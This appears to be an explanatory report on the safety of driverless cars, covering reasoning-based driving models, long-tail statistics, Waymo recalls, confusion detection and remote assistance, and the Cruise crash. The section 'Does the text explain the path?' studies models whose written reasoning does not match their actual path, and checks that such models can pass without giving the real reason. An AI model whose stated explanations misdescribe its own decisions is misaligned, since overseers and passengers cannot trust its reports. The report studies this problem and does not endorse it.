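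Making the reasoning model bigger has not made its planned path much more accurate either. NVIDIA released the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super to help train smaller models. On 1,434 challenging clips, its path error was 0.911 metres, half a centimetre less than the smaller Alpamayo 1.5's. It scored 1.50 in a simulator, compared with 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the error ranges overlap. In a test of reasoning about road scenes, it scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. General models may already explain road scenes better than NVIDIA's specialised ones. Using such explanations to choose a better path seems harder than producing them.

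### Tests on rare scenes

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025) contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. Such situations often have more than one good response. If a branch has fallen across half the lane, a careful driver might wait for oncoming traffic or edge past within the lane, and a score based on distance from one recorded path would penalise one of these choices. Waymo therefore asked people to rate different paths and scores a model by how closely its path matches the ones they preferred. A vision-language model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 driving challenge, which used this dataset.

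*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added labels to 416,119 frames from the dataset. Each label connects an object's position in the image with what the object implies, what the car should do and which path it should take. Training on these labels improved both reasoning and path prediction across eight models. It also cut the average computing time by 0.32 seconds per frame, partly because the models wrote less. Before this training, the models must have taken at least 0.32 seconds per frame on average, far longer than Alpamayo-R1. All eight were vision-language models, so the experiment does not show whether a network like KE:SAI's would do as well in these scenes.

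Even collections of rare scenes contain few extreme ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as unusual enough to affect how a car should drive. Work zones make up a large share of them. On the paper's ten-point scale of difficulty, 81% of the clips score 5 or 6, and 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. A model can therefore get a high average score on such a benchmark and still do badly in the few scenes that are most like a traffic break or a wrong-way driver.

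### Misplaced and invented objects

A vision-language model may recognise an object without locating it accurately. NVIDIA tested this by having models draw boxes around objects in camera images and comparing each box with the correct one. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model of about the same size as Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.17. A box of exactly the right size would get that score if it were shifted sideways by about 70% of its width. At a construction site, an error like that could put a cone on the wrong side of the car's path.

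Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.71, equivalent to an error of about 17% of the box's width, so training on road scenes can correct much of this weakness. NVIDIA ran the test on its own data, which may favour its own model. The problem matters less in Waymo's design because the fast network can measure an object's position with lidar and radar.

The text may also misdescribe the scene. NVIDIA found that a model trained only to imitate labelled reasoning could invent causes or miss real ones. It described one construction site as ordinary traffic. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A larger model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5, and the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5. After this training, the model mentioned the cones and barriers at the construction site.

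Errors remain common in other models trained in similar ways. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to check models' descriptions of about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany against the images. For a model whose reinforcement learning rewarded only accurate paths, 52% of the descriptions were rated consistent with the image. The best of the other training methods raised this to 77%. Gemini also makes mistakes, but its ratings on this question agreed with the majority of human reviewers about 87% of the time.

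Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which a model had given an object as the reason for its decision, erased that object from the images and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object. The models therefore base the objects they name on the images, not just on what is usual in such a place.

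### Does the text explain the path?

Developers often present written reasoning as a way to find out why a car did something. That works only if the reasoning helps to determine the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by rewriting the text, leaving the images unchanged, and measuring how far the path shifted. For example, they changed a decision to move left round a stopped lorry into a decision to move right. They subtracted the shift that a harmless rewording caused. For comparison, they measured the shift when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shift in path for three models on 349 recorded driving events.

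| Model | Decision in the text changed | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA, a research model, reacted more when its text was removed than when the text's meaning was changed. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but changing the meaning had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Its path still ended an average of 2.1 metres from where it would otherwise have ended, more than half a lane's width, so the text had some influence.

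A weak influence of the text on the car's path is not always bad for safety. If the text describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the path should follow the cameras. But a weak influence makes the text a poor explanation of what the car did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched the direction given in their own unedited text. On a different set of recordings, AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The second figure may be too low, because the team judged direction by where the path ended, several seconds later. Alpamayo's text often describes a "nudge", a small movement to one side and back. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left round a parked van will still end up further right. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem, and it also showed a fairly weak link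 between text and path.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by removing information during training. Planning scores hardly changed without written reasoning, but fell sharply without the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. KE:SAI describes why a network might come to depend on such inputs. In most recorded driving, a car's current speed is a good guide to its speed a moment later, so a network can do well in training by keeping its current speed, but then brake too late when the car in front slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI withholds speed and route points until the network has learned to interpret the images.

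NVIDIA's remedy is to reward the model when its written reasoning agrees with the path it plans. When the reinforcement learning for Alpamayo-R1 rewarded only good reasoning, the text improved but its agreement with the path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised the figure to 85% and also reduced the path error. The agreement check compares only broad categories of speed and steering, so a model can pass it even if the reason it gives had nothing to do with its choice.

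Foutter and colleagues, who include an NVIDIA researcher, tried a stricter version. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links running from the image through the scene description and the justification to the path. Rewarding accurate paths alone produced fully consistent answers 43% of the time. Using Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward raised this to 61% but increased the path error by about 4%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's judgements and Gemini also graded the results. The team acknowledges that even a fully consistent answer may not describe how the model made its decision.

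To test how models respond to sudden danger, the same team used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to 66 ordinary street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 produced a suitable text response in 17% of cases and a suitable path in 15%, but its path followed from a correct account of the hazard in only 4.6%. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down.

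The model trained with Pinocchio scored 7.6%. The team describes this as 1.6 times better, but in a test of 66 scenes the difference is five successes instead of three, which could easily be chance. The low scores are also a poor guide to performance on real roads, because none of the models had trained on artificially altered images. The new model's path responded to the hazard in 32% of cases but its text did so in only 18%, so the model must sometimes have reacted to a danger that its explanation left out.

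## Whether driving data and simulation can cover rare situations

Developers keep retraining their software on the mistakes their cars make. Whether they can ever stop depends on how many kinds of unusual situation occur on the roads, and on how well software trained on some of them handles the rest.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle while driving straight along a lane meant for turning. A Waymo wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reported that this was one of two minor collisions in quick succession. Waymo's training data must have contained many tow trucks, pickups and turning lanes, but the software failed to handle this combination of them.

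### Estimating how much is still unseen

Nobody can list the situations that a fleet has not yet met, but its records allow an estimate of how often the next one will be new. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of events recorded so far, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

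Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events. Thirty kinds, such as debris on the road and double-parked lorries, account for 880 of them, and each of the other 120 is the only one of its kind. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is then about 12%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded event in turn as the next one and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. For 120 of the 1,000 events, it doesn't.

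How fast this chance falls depends on the tail of the distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of all events. The table compares an invented heavy-tailed distribution with one that has only 472 kinds of event, all equally common. The chance starts at 12% in both.

| Events recorded | Kinds seen once (heavy tail) | Chance the next is new (heavy tail) | Chance the next is new (472 equal kinds) |
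|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 760 | 7.6% | Less than one in a billion |
| 100,000 | 4,800 | 4.8% | Practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3.0% | Practically zero |

In the heavy-tailed column, the number of kinds seen once grows in proportion to $N^{0.8}$, so the chance that the next event is of a new kind shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-0.2}$. Halving that chance takes 32 times as many events, but would take only four times as many if the exponent were 0.5. No operator has published the counts needed to tell which exponent is closer to the truth.

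As a fleet grows, the news could carry more reports of strange mistakes even while the cars get steadily better per mile. Suppose Waymo's fleet becomes five times as large, as the company plans, by the time its total experience has grown tenfold. In the heavy-tailed example, each unusual event is then 37% less likely to be of a new kind, but the fleet meets five times as many unusual events, so new kinds turn up about three times as often.

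The estimate depends on how finely events are categorized, because finer categories leave more events as the only one of their kind. It also assumes that future driving will produce the same mix of events as past driving, which is untrue when a company starts driving in a snowy city or on freeways.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can cover rare situations by collecting more driving data. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) gives an early version of his argument, which is that if real-world surprises have a heavy tail, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough.

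More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compared training data to lottery tickets. Someone trying to learn Powerball's payouts from a million tickets would almost certainly not see a grand prize, which only one ticket in 292 million wins. Koopman reckons that the chance of a death in a car crash, per mile driven, is about the same as the chance of winning that prize with three tickets, or one in 97 million. The events that matter most are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

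Combinations of ordinary features make rare situations a larger share of what a car meets. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must stay until the worker turns the sign round. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. Most of them make no difference to how a car should drive, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

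Koopman also points out that retraining on a known problem may not fix it, as with Waymo's school bus updates. He speculates that end-to-end learning is partly responsible, because engineers cannot easily tell which new data will change an unwanted behaviour.

He accepts that developers don't need to catch every case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That estimate does not follow from his argument, however, and the timing depends heavily on how well future models handle situations they have not seen.

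### The reply from scaling

Developers who put their faith in scale expect larger models, trained on more data, to cope better with new situations. The crux is easier to see if the overall chance of a mistake in an unusual event is split in two:

$$P(\text{mistake}) = P(\text{new}) \times P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{new}) + P(\text{familiar}) \times P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{familiar})$$

After the heavy-tailed fleet has recorded 100,000 events, 4.8% of events are new. If the software mishandles half of the new events and 1% of the familiar ones, it makes a mistake in about 3.4% of all unusual events. If it generalised better and mishandled only a tenth of the new events, this would fall to 1.4%. To reach 1.4% just by making new events rarer, the fleet would have to record more than 3,000 times as many events. At that rate, two-thirds of the remaining mistakes would involve familiar situations,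 where Koopman's point about failed retraining applies.

The best public evidence on scale comes from Waymo itself. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to take in 5 seconds of movement and predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The lowest loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) followed this curve:

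$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

$C$ is the amount of computing used in training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Because $b$ is negative, the first term shrinks by the same proportion each time $C$ grows tenfold, but the total never falls below $L_\infty$. The best way to use ten times as much computing was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

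The loss was already flattening at the largest budgets. Some of the remaining loss may reflect real unpredictability, since people do not always know which way they will turn. The team thinks more likely causes are the limited amount of data, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. If so, better data would reduce the loss further.

Baniodeh and colleagues then let the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, in scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far along its route than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve as training increased. This result was important because several earlier studies had found that models with better prediction scores did not drive better.

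The study does not report results for rare events separately. Its data include construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles, but most of the data show routine driving, such as going straight. A situation that fills 0.03% of driving time would take up about 134 of the 447,000 hours. If predictions for it became twice as bad, the average loss would rise by only about 0.03%, which is too little to notice. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear five or six times in the whole collection. The simulated scenarios are more relevant to rare events, but the team does not break them down by type.

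The team also found that, for the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, and needed far more data relative to its size. The team suspects this is partly because models need many examples to learn uncommon manoeuvres, which would support Koopman's argument.

The other finding, which helps the companies, is that models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict how the Waymo would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving. Every car records many other drivers, some of whom do things that a safety driver never would. Waymo's driverless fleet now covers more than 5.6 million miles a week, so its supply of such observations is growing fast. However, all the data in the study came from Waymo's own sensors, and recordings from other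 sources may be less useful.

Selecting data better may also help more than adding more of the same. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30,000 hours of driving in which increasing the share of rare scenarios brought significant gains.

### Finding and making rare events

The easiest place to find rare events is in the fleet's existing recordings. Software can search the logs for hard braking, calls to remote assistance, and actions by road users to which the prediction model had assigned a very low probability. Engineers can also use a vision-language model to search for scenes that match a description, such as "person in the road holding a flare".

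Searches of driving data that rely on the car's signs of trouble miss its confident mistakes, such as driving smoothly into a closed lane. Engineers learn of these mistakes from other sources, such as road crews, passengers or the police.

Engineers can also create rare situations by altering recordings of ordinary drives, for example by moving an oncoming car into the wrong lane or making a pedestrian step out a second later. The road and most of the traffic stay as recorded. Testing the whole system also requires camera images that match the altered scene, so software builds a three-dimensional model from the recording and works out what the cameras would have captured from a new position. The results get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, because the original cameras never captured some of what would be visible from there, such as the far side of a parked van.

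Adding many such scenes can distort what a prediction model learns. Suppose one oncoming car in 100,000 really crosses the centre line, but one in ten does so in the training scenes. A model that took those scenes at face value would expect wrong-way drivers everywhere, and the car would keep braking for nothing. Engineers can correct for this by giving each example a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{frequency on real roads}}{\text{frequency in training}} = \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

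Each wrong-way example then adds only a ten-thousandth of its normal penalty to the total. The model still learns from thousands of varied examples how a car moves once it has crossed the line, without overestimating how likely a car is to cross. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the real frequency, which may be little more than a guess for very rare events.

A generative world model can produce scenes that no car has recorded. It is a neural network trained on video to predict what the sensors will record next from past recordings and the car's actions. The driving software receives a generated image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image to fit that action, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can describe the scene they want in a line of text. Wayve's GAIA-1, an early example from 2023, was trained on 4,700 hours of driving. In February 2026 Waymo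 announced a world model that produces matching camera and lidar data. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose system from Google DeepMind. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant on the road.

World models address part of Koopman's argument, because developers no longer have to wait for an event to happen. But they still have to think of the event or generate enough random variations to come across it, and the tow truck in Phoenix was not an obvious event to simulate.

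A simulation may also look realistic but get the consequences wrong. In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the car had detected the water, more pictures of floods would not have helped much. A useful simulation would have had to show what happens when a car drives into water that deep.

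### How realistic are simulated people?

The simplest simulated road users repeat recorded movements. If the simulated car brakes where the original car did not, the simulated vehicle behind may drive straight through it. More advanced simulators use neural networks that imitate recorded people and can react. Baniodeh and colleagues used a simulation with both kinds of road user.

Waymo runs a public competition that scores how realistic simulated road users are. Each entry continues a recorded scene in 32 ways, and the organisers estimate from these how probable the real outcome was. If a real pedestrian walked at 1.4 metres per second and 8 of the 32 simulated versions walked at about that speed, the real speed gets a probability of 25%. The organisers do the same for acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and departures from the road, and combine the results into a score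 between 0 and 1.

This is a sensible test of ordinary behaviour, but it hardly penalises a simulator for leaving out rare behaviour. If one recorded scene in 100,000 contains a wrong-way driver, omitting wrong-way drivers lowers a simulator's average score by at most 0.00001 points.

Simulated people may also lack the behaviours that the car fails to predict. If they and the car's prediction model were trained on the same recordings, the simulated people will tend to do what the model predicts, and the car will pass its tests too easily.

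People also treat driverless cars differently from other cars. In San Francisco, for example, a unicyclist seemed to be guiding a Waymo back to its own side of the road. Recordings of safety drivers would hardly ever contain such behaviour.

Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none are left. If the car crashes in a plausible simulated scene, engineers have a specific problem to fix. Even a thousand successful runs show only that the car can cope with people as the simulator models them. Waymo's June 2026 update for construction zones presumably passed the company's simulated tests, but it did not keep the cars out of closed lanes.

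### What Waymo's recalls show

If Waymo were about to run out of situations to fix, one might expect its recalls to stop. The table lists its recalls from 2024 to November 2026. The vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA and, for the first recall and the one over school buses, from Shepardson and from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

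| Date | Situation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | 444 |
| June 2024 | Utility pole beside an alley | 672 |
| May 2025 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
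| November 2026 | Junctions where people direct traffic | 4,488 |

The last column mostly reflects the size of the fleet, not how often the fault caused trouble. The flood recall followed one incident, while NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers over two years, none of which injured anyone. The dates can also mislead, because Waymo had finished replacing the faulty software in December 2024, more than four months before it decided on the barrier recall.

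Waymo filed two recalls in 2024 and four in 2026, while the number of cars involved grew roughly eightfold between the two years, so recalls per vehicle fell to about a quarter of the earlier rate. That is encouraging, but a falling rate is also consistent with Koopman's argument. The two sides disagree about whether it will fall far enough, and eight recalls are too few to settle that. Waymo also expanded onto freeways and into new cities during this period, where its cars faced situations the earlier fleet could not have met.

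If the two recalls over closed freeway lanes count as one kind, the eight recalls cover seven kinds of problem, six of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate gives a 75% chance that the next recall will concern a new kind. If the pole and the gates also count as one kind, "fixed obstacles", the chance drops to 50%. With so few recalls, these estimates are little more than illustrations, but neither suggests that Waymo is running out of new kinds of problem.

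The table better shows whether individual fixes last. Waymo has not had to issue a second recall for towed vehicles, poles or gates, so those fixes seem to have lasted, or at least to have made the mistakes rare. For the pole, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists a map update as well as new software. The fixes for school buses and closed freeway lanes did not last. Those situations also depend more on context. A gate is always an obstacle, whereas a lane between two rows of cones may be the closed part of the road or the only open part.

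In two cases, Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away. After the flood incident, it used weather controls and map changes to avoid faster roads that were likely to flood, and in November it took its cars off freeways. Both measures reduce the risk immediately by shrinking the operational design domain, but the cars still have to learn to handle the situation before they can return.

A software update can also make a car worse at something earlier versions did well. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate previous experience. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks whether Waymo's cars had been passing school buses all along or had started doing so in the autumn of 2025. If the behaviour was new, the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were a poor guide to how the current version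 would behave around school buses.

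## How a car notices that it does not understand, and what it does then

A remote assistant can usually help a driverless car only if the car requests it. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks request help in certain situations, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo told Markey that its assistants do not watch the cars and wait for trouble. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when software assigns them a request, which can come from the car or from a passenger. If the car is empty or the passenger notices nothing, the software has to detect that it does not understand the situation.

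### Signs of confusion

The simplest sign that a car does not understand a scene is low confidence. If its perception network puts the probability that someone is a construction worker at 55% and a police officer at 45%, the car has a reason to request help, because it may need to respond differently to each.

Disagreement between models is another sign that a car does not understand a scene. Engineers can train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their predictions. These mostly match in familiar scenes, but in an unfamiliar one, three networks might predict that a van will turn and two that it will go straight. Waymo's cars could in principle compare their fast and slow networks in the same way and request help when the two conflict. But networks trained on the same recordings can all give the same wrong answer.

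Software can also check whether a scene is unlike the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites one method in which a network compresses its input into a short list of numbers, and a scene is suspect if its numbers are far from the usual ones. Such checks can fail. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind found that networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. A strange scene may also be harmless, like a man in a chicken costume on the pavement, while an empty lane behind a row of cones looks ordinary but may be unsafe to enter.

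A stalled plan is easier to detect. The planner may find no acceptable path, or the car may stand still through a whole green light. The car can detect either sign without understanding the scene, but neither appears if it has found a clear path into a closed lane.

Finally, developers can write fixed rules that make the car ask a person for help, however confident its software is. May Mobility's cars need a person's approval for some choices outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo's cars ask about ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Such rules can catch mistakes that the software is confident about, but only if the car recognises that a rule applies. A rule to ask before entering a closed lane does not help if the car has not detected the closure. Rules that apply too often can also overload the remote staff, as happened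 when San Francisco's traffic lights lost power in December 2025.

### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the judgements it makes with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To test this, engineers sort judgements into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

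$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Suppose the software makes 1,000 judgements with 70% confidence and gets 700 right, and another 1,000 with 99% confidence and gets 950 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 4 percentage points, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 2 points. Even with an error of only 2 points, the software made 50 mistakes in the second group, where its confidence implied 10.

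Neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers can correct this by scaling down a network's confidence scores until they match its accuracy on recordings it was not trained on, but the correction may not hold in situations missing from those recordings.

Good average calibration can also hide a serious weakness. If software makes 100,000 judgements, all with 99% confidence, and exactly 1,000 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on average. But if 100 of those judgements concern closed freeway lanes, the software could be wrong about 50 of them and make the other 950 mistakes elsewhere. To find the problem, engineers would have to test closed lanes separately, and they may have few examples.

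### A detector tested on driving data

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector that monitors the errors of a prediction model. The car predicts where other road users will go, finds out moments later where they went, and checks whether its errors have become unusually large. The detector builds on a standard statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

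$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln \frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, $f(x_t)$ is how probable such an error is in familiar traffic, and $g(x_t)$ is how probable it is in unfamiliar traffic. Errors typical of unfamiliar traffic increase the total $W_t$, and ordinary errors bring it back towards zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the total starts at zero, each unusual error adds 0.5 and the threshold is 5, the alarm comes after ten unusual errors in a row. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

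Nobody knows $g$ for a situation that has never occurred, so the researchers tested the detector with different amounts of knowledge about $g$. With full knowledge, the detector took an average of 8.2 steps to raise an alarm and had an AUROC of 0.95. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.) When $g$ was unknown, the average delay rose to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell to 0.895, while the false alarm rate stayed stable. The results for unknown $g$ are the better guide to new situations on real roads.

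At ten steps a second, 12.4 steps take about 1.2 seconds, and a car doing 65 mph covers 36 metres in that time. That would be quick enough for many problems on city streets, but it uses up much of the time available to avoid a wrong-way driver.

The researchers call their system ready for deployment. That seems premature, because even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those moments but also raises an alarm in 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 moments it would give 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A car could respond to such an alarm by slowing down a little or running further checks, but it could not call a person each time.

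This kind of detector also depends on other road users doing something unexpected. A driver who crosses the centre line would soon cause large prediction errors, but an empty closed lane might cause none, because there is nobody in it whose movements the car could mispredict.

### When the car should ask

Asking has a cost, including delay for the passengers and the traffic behind, and the remote assistant's time. A car should ask when the probability $p$ that it would make a mistake on its own, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is greater than the cost of asking:

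$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{ask}}$$

If a mistake has a penalty of $C_{\text{error}} = 1{,}000$ and a question has a penalty of $C_{\text{ask}} = 5$, the car should ask whenever $p$, its risk of making a mistake, is above 0.5%. The remote assistant may also be wrong, with probability $q$. Asking then lowers the risk only from $p$ to $q$, so the rule becomes $(p - q) \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{ask}}$. If $q$ is 1%, the car should ask when $p$ is above 1.5%.

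Waymo appears to set a low threshold for requesting help. It told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests on their own before an assistant answers. An unnecessary request does little harm if the car can keep working out what to do while it waits. Because an answer typically takes seconds to arrive, Waymo does not rely on remote assistance to avoid collisions.

The rule works only if the car's estimate of $p$ is roughly right. Suppose the software puts the chance of a mistake at 0.1% in a type of scene where it is wrong half the time. It then calculates an expected cost of 1 instead of 500, so the car doesn't ask.

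In this example, which also uses invented figures, a car meets 1,000 hard situations. It asks about 900 of them and gets a wrong answer 1% of the time, which leads to 9 errors. It is confident about the other 100, so it does not ask, and it gets half of them wrong. That adds 50 errors, for a total of 59. The table compares three possible changes.

| Change | Errors after asking | Errors without asking | Total |
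|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Remote assistants are never wrong | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The car also asks about half of the other 100 | 9.5 | 25 | 34.5 |
| The car asks about 100 fewer, and gets 10 of those wrong | 8 | 60 | 68 |

Most of the errors come from the 10% of situations in which the car is confident, so even perfect remote assistants would prevent only 9 of the 59. Teaching the car to recognise half of these situations as doubtful would prevent far more. This assumes that the car is often wrong in those 100 situations. If it got only 5% of them wrong, they would add 5 errors, and the quality of the remote answers would matter more.

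The last row shows why a falling number of requests is hard to interpret. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to, but it treats the figures as a trade secret. Motional, another developer of driverless taxis, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. The drop is a plausible sign of progress, but requests would also fall if the software simply became more confident. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how often the cars made mistakes without asking for help.

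### Whether the cars in closed lanes asked for help

No public record appears to show whether the Waymos that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 had sent requests for help. Waymo's report to NHTSA on the April and May entries describes what the software did wrong but mentions no requests. In Claims Journal's account of the November recalls, Waymo says only that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. When California's DMV gave KQED its reasons for the freeway ban, it cited only the entries and the attempt to pass the traffic break.

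The known causes suggest that at least some of the cars did not request help from remote assistants before entering. The cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the signs at closed ramps, so nothing probably prompted them to request help with a closure. A car that moved between cones to avoid another hazard would have had no time to wait for an answer. Waymo gave its remote assistants more scope after the spring entries, but this helps only if the car, a passenger or someone else alerts them.

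### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

When a car cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. The companies that replied to Markey describe different ways to do this. An Aurora truck that gets no answer to a request may pull off the freeway. Zoox gives pulling over as an example. A Motional car comes to a controlled stop and stays there until staff reach it, if nobody can solve the problem remotely. If a Waymo loses its connection to remote assistance, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

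Stopping in the lane is quick and requires little understanding of the surroundings, but it can be dangerous on a fast road. A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, that driver will hit it unless there is room to steer round it. On a narrow city street, a stopped car may block a fire engine.

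Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move while it may be misreading the scene. It might cross the path of a cyclist or stop on a shoulder that an ambulance needs. A car can also detect a hazard and fail to stop, as described in the flood recall that Waymo filed with NHTSA.

A planner that assigns no penalty to stopping will stop too often. The penalty should depend on the place, and should be high in a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or at the entrance to a fire station.

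### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi steered slightly to the right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to NHTSA's record of the later recall, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

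With a person underneath it, the taxi should have stayed where it was. Pulling over would have been reasonable if another car had struck its side. Researchers writing in The Conversation point out that a human driver who loses sight of someone they have just hit knows the person is still there and would stop and check, whereas Cruise's software did not make that inference.

Cruise spent about three weeks looking through past driving data and running simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, with the resulting update, the car would have stayed still. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that California had by then taken away Cruise's permit to operate without a driver, after claims that the company had shown officials a video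 of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back. NHTSA eventually closed its investigation because Cruise had carried out the recall and gone out of business.

A rule that a car must stay still after every impact until a person has checked the camera images could have prevented the dragging, even though the software misunderstood the collision. The rule would also lead to more blocked lanes after minor bumps, and some danger on freeways. Waymo told Markey that its cars are instead designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. It did not describe any exceptions for when somebody may be under the car, though it would be surprising if there were none after the Cruise crash.

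### Stopped cars that block the road

People were complaining about stopped driverless cars before the Cruise crash. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority wrote to state regulators about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or even hours. The authority thought the emergency calls it knew of covered only a fraction of these stops, because many happened late at night. That year, activists found they could disable a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

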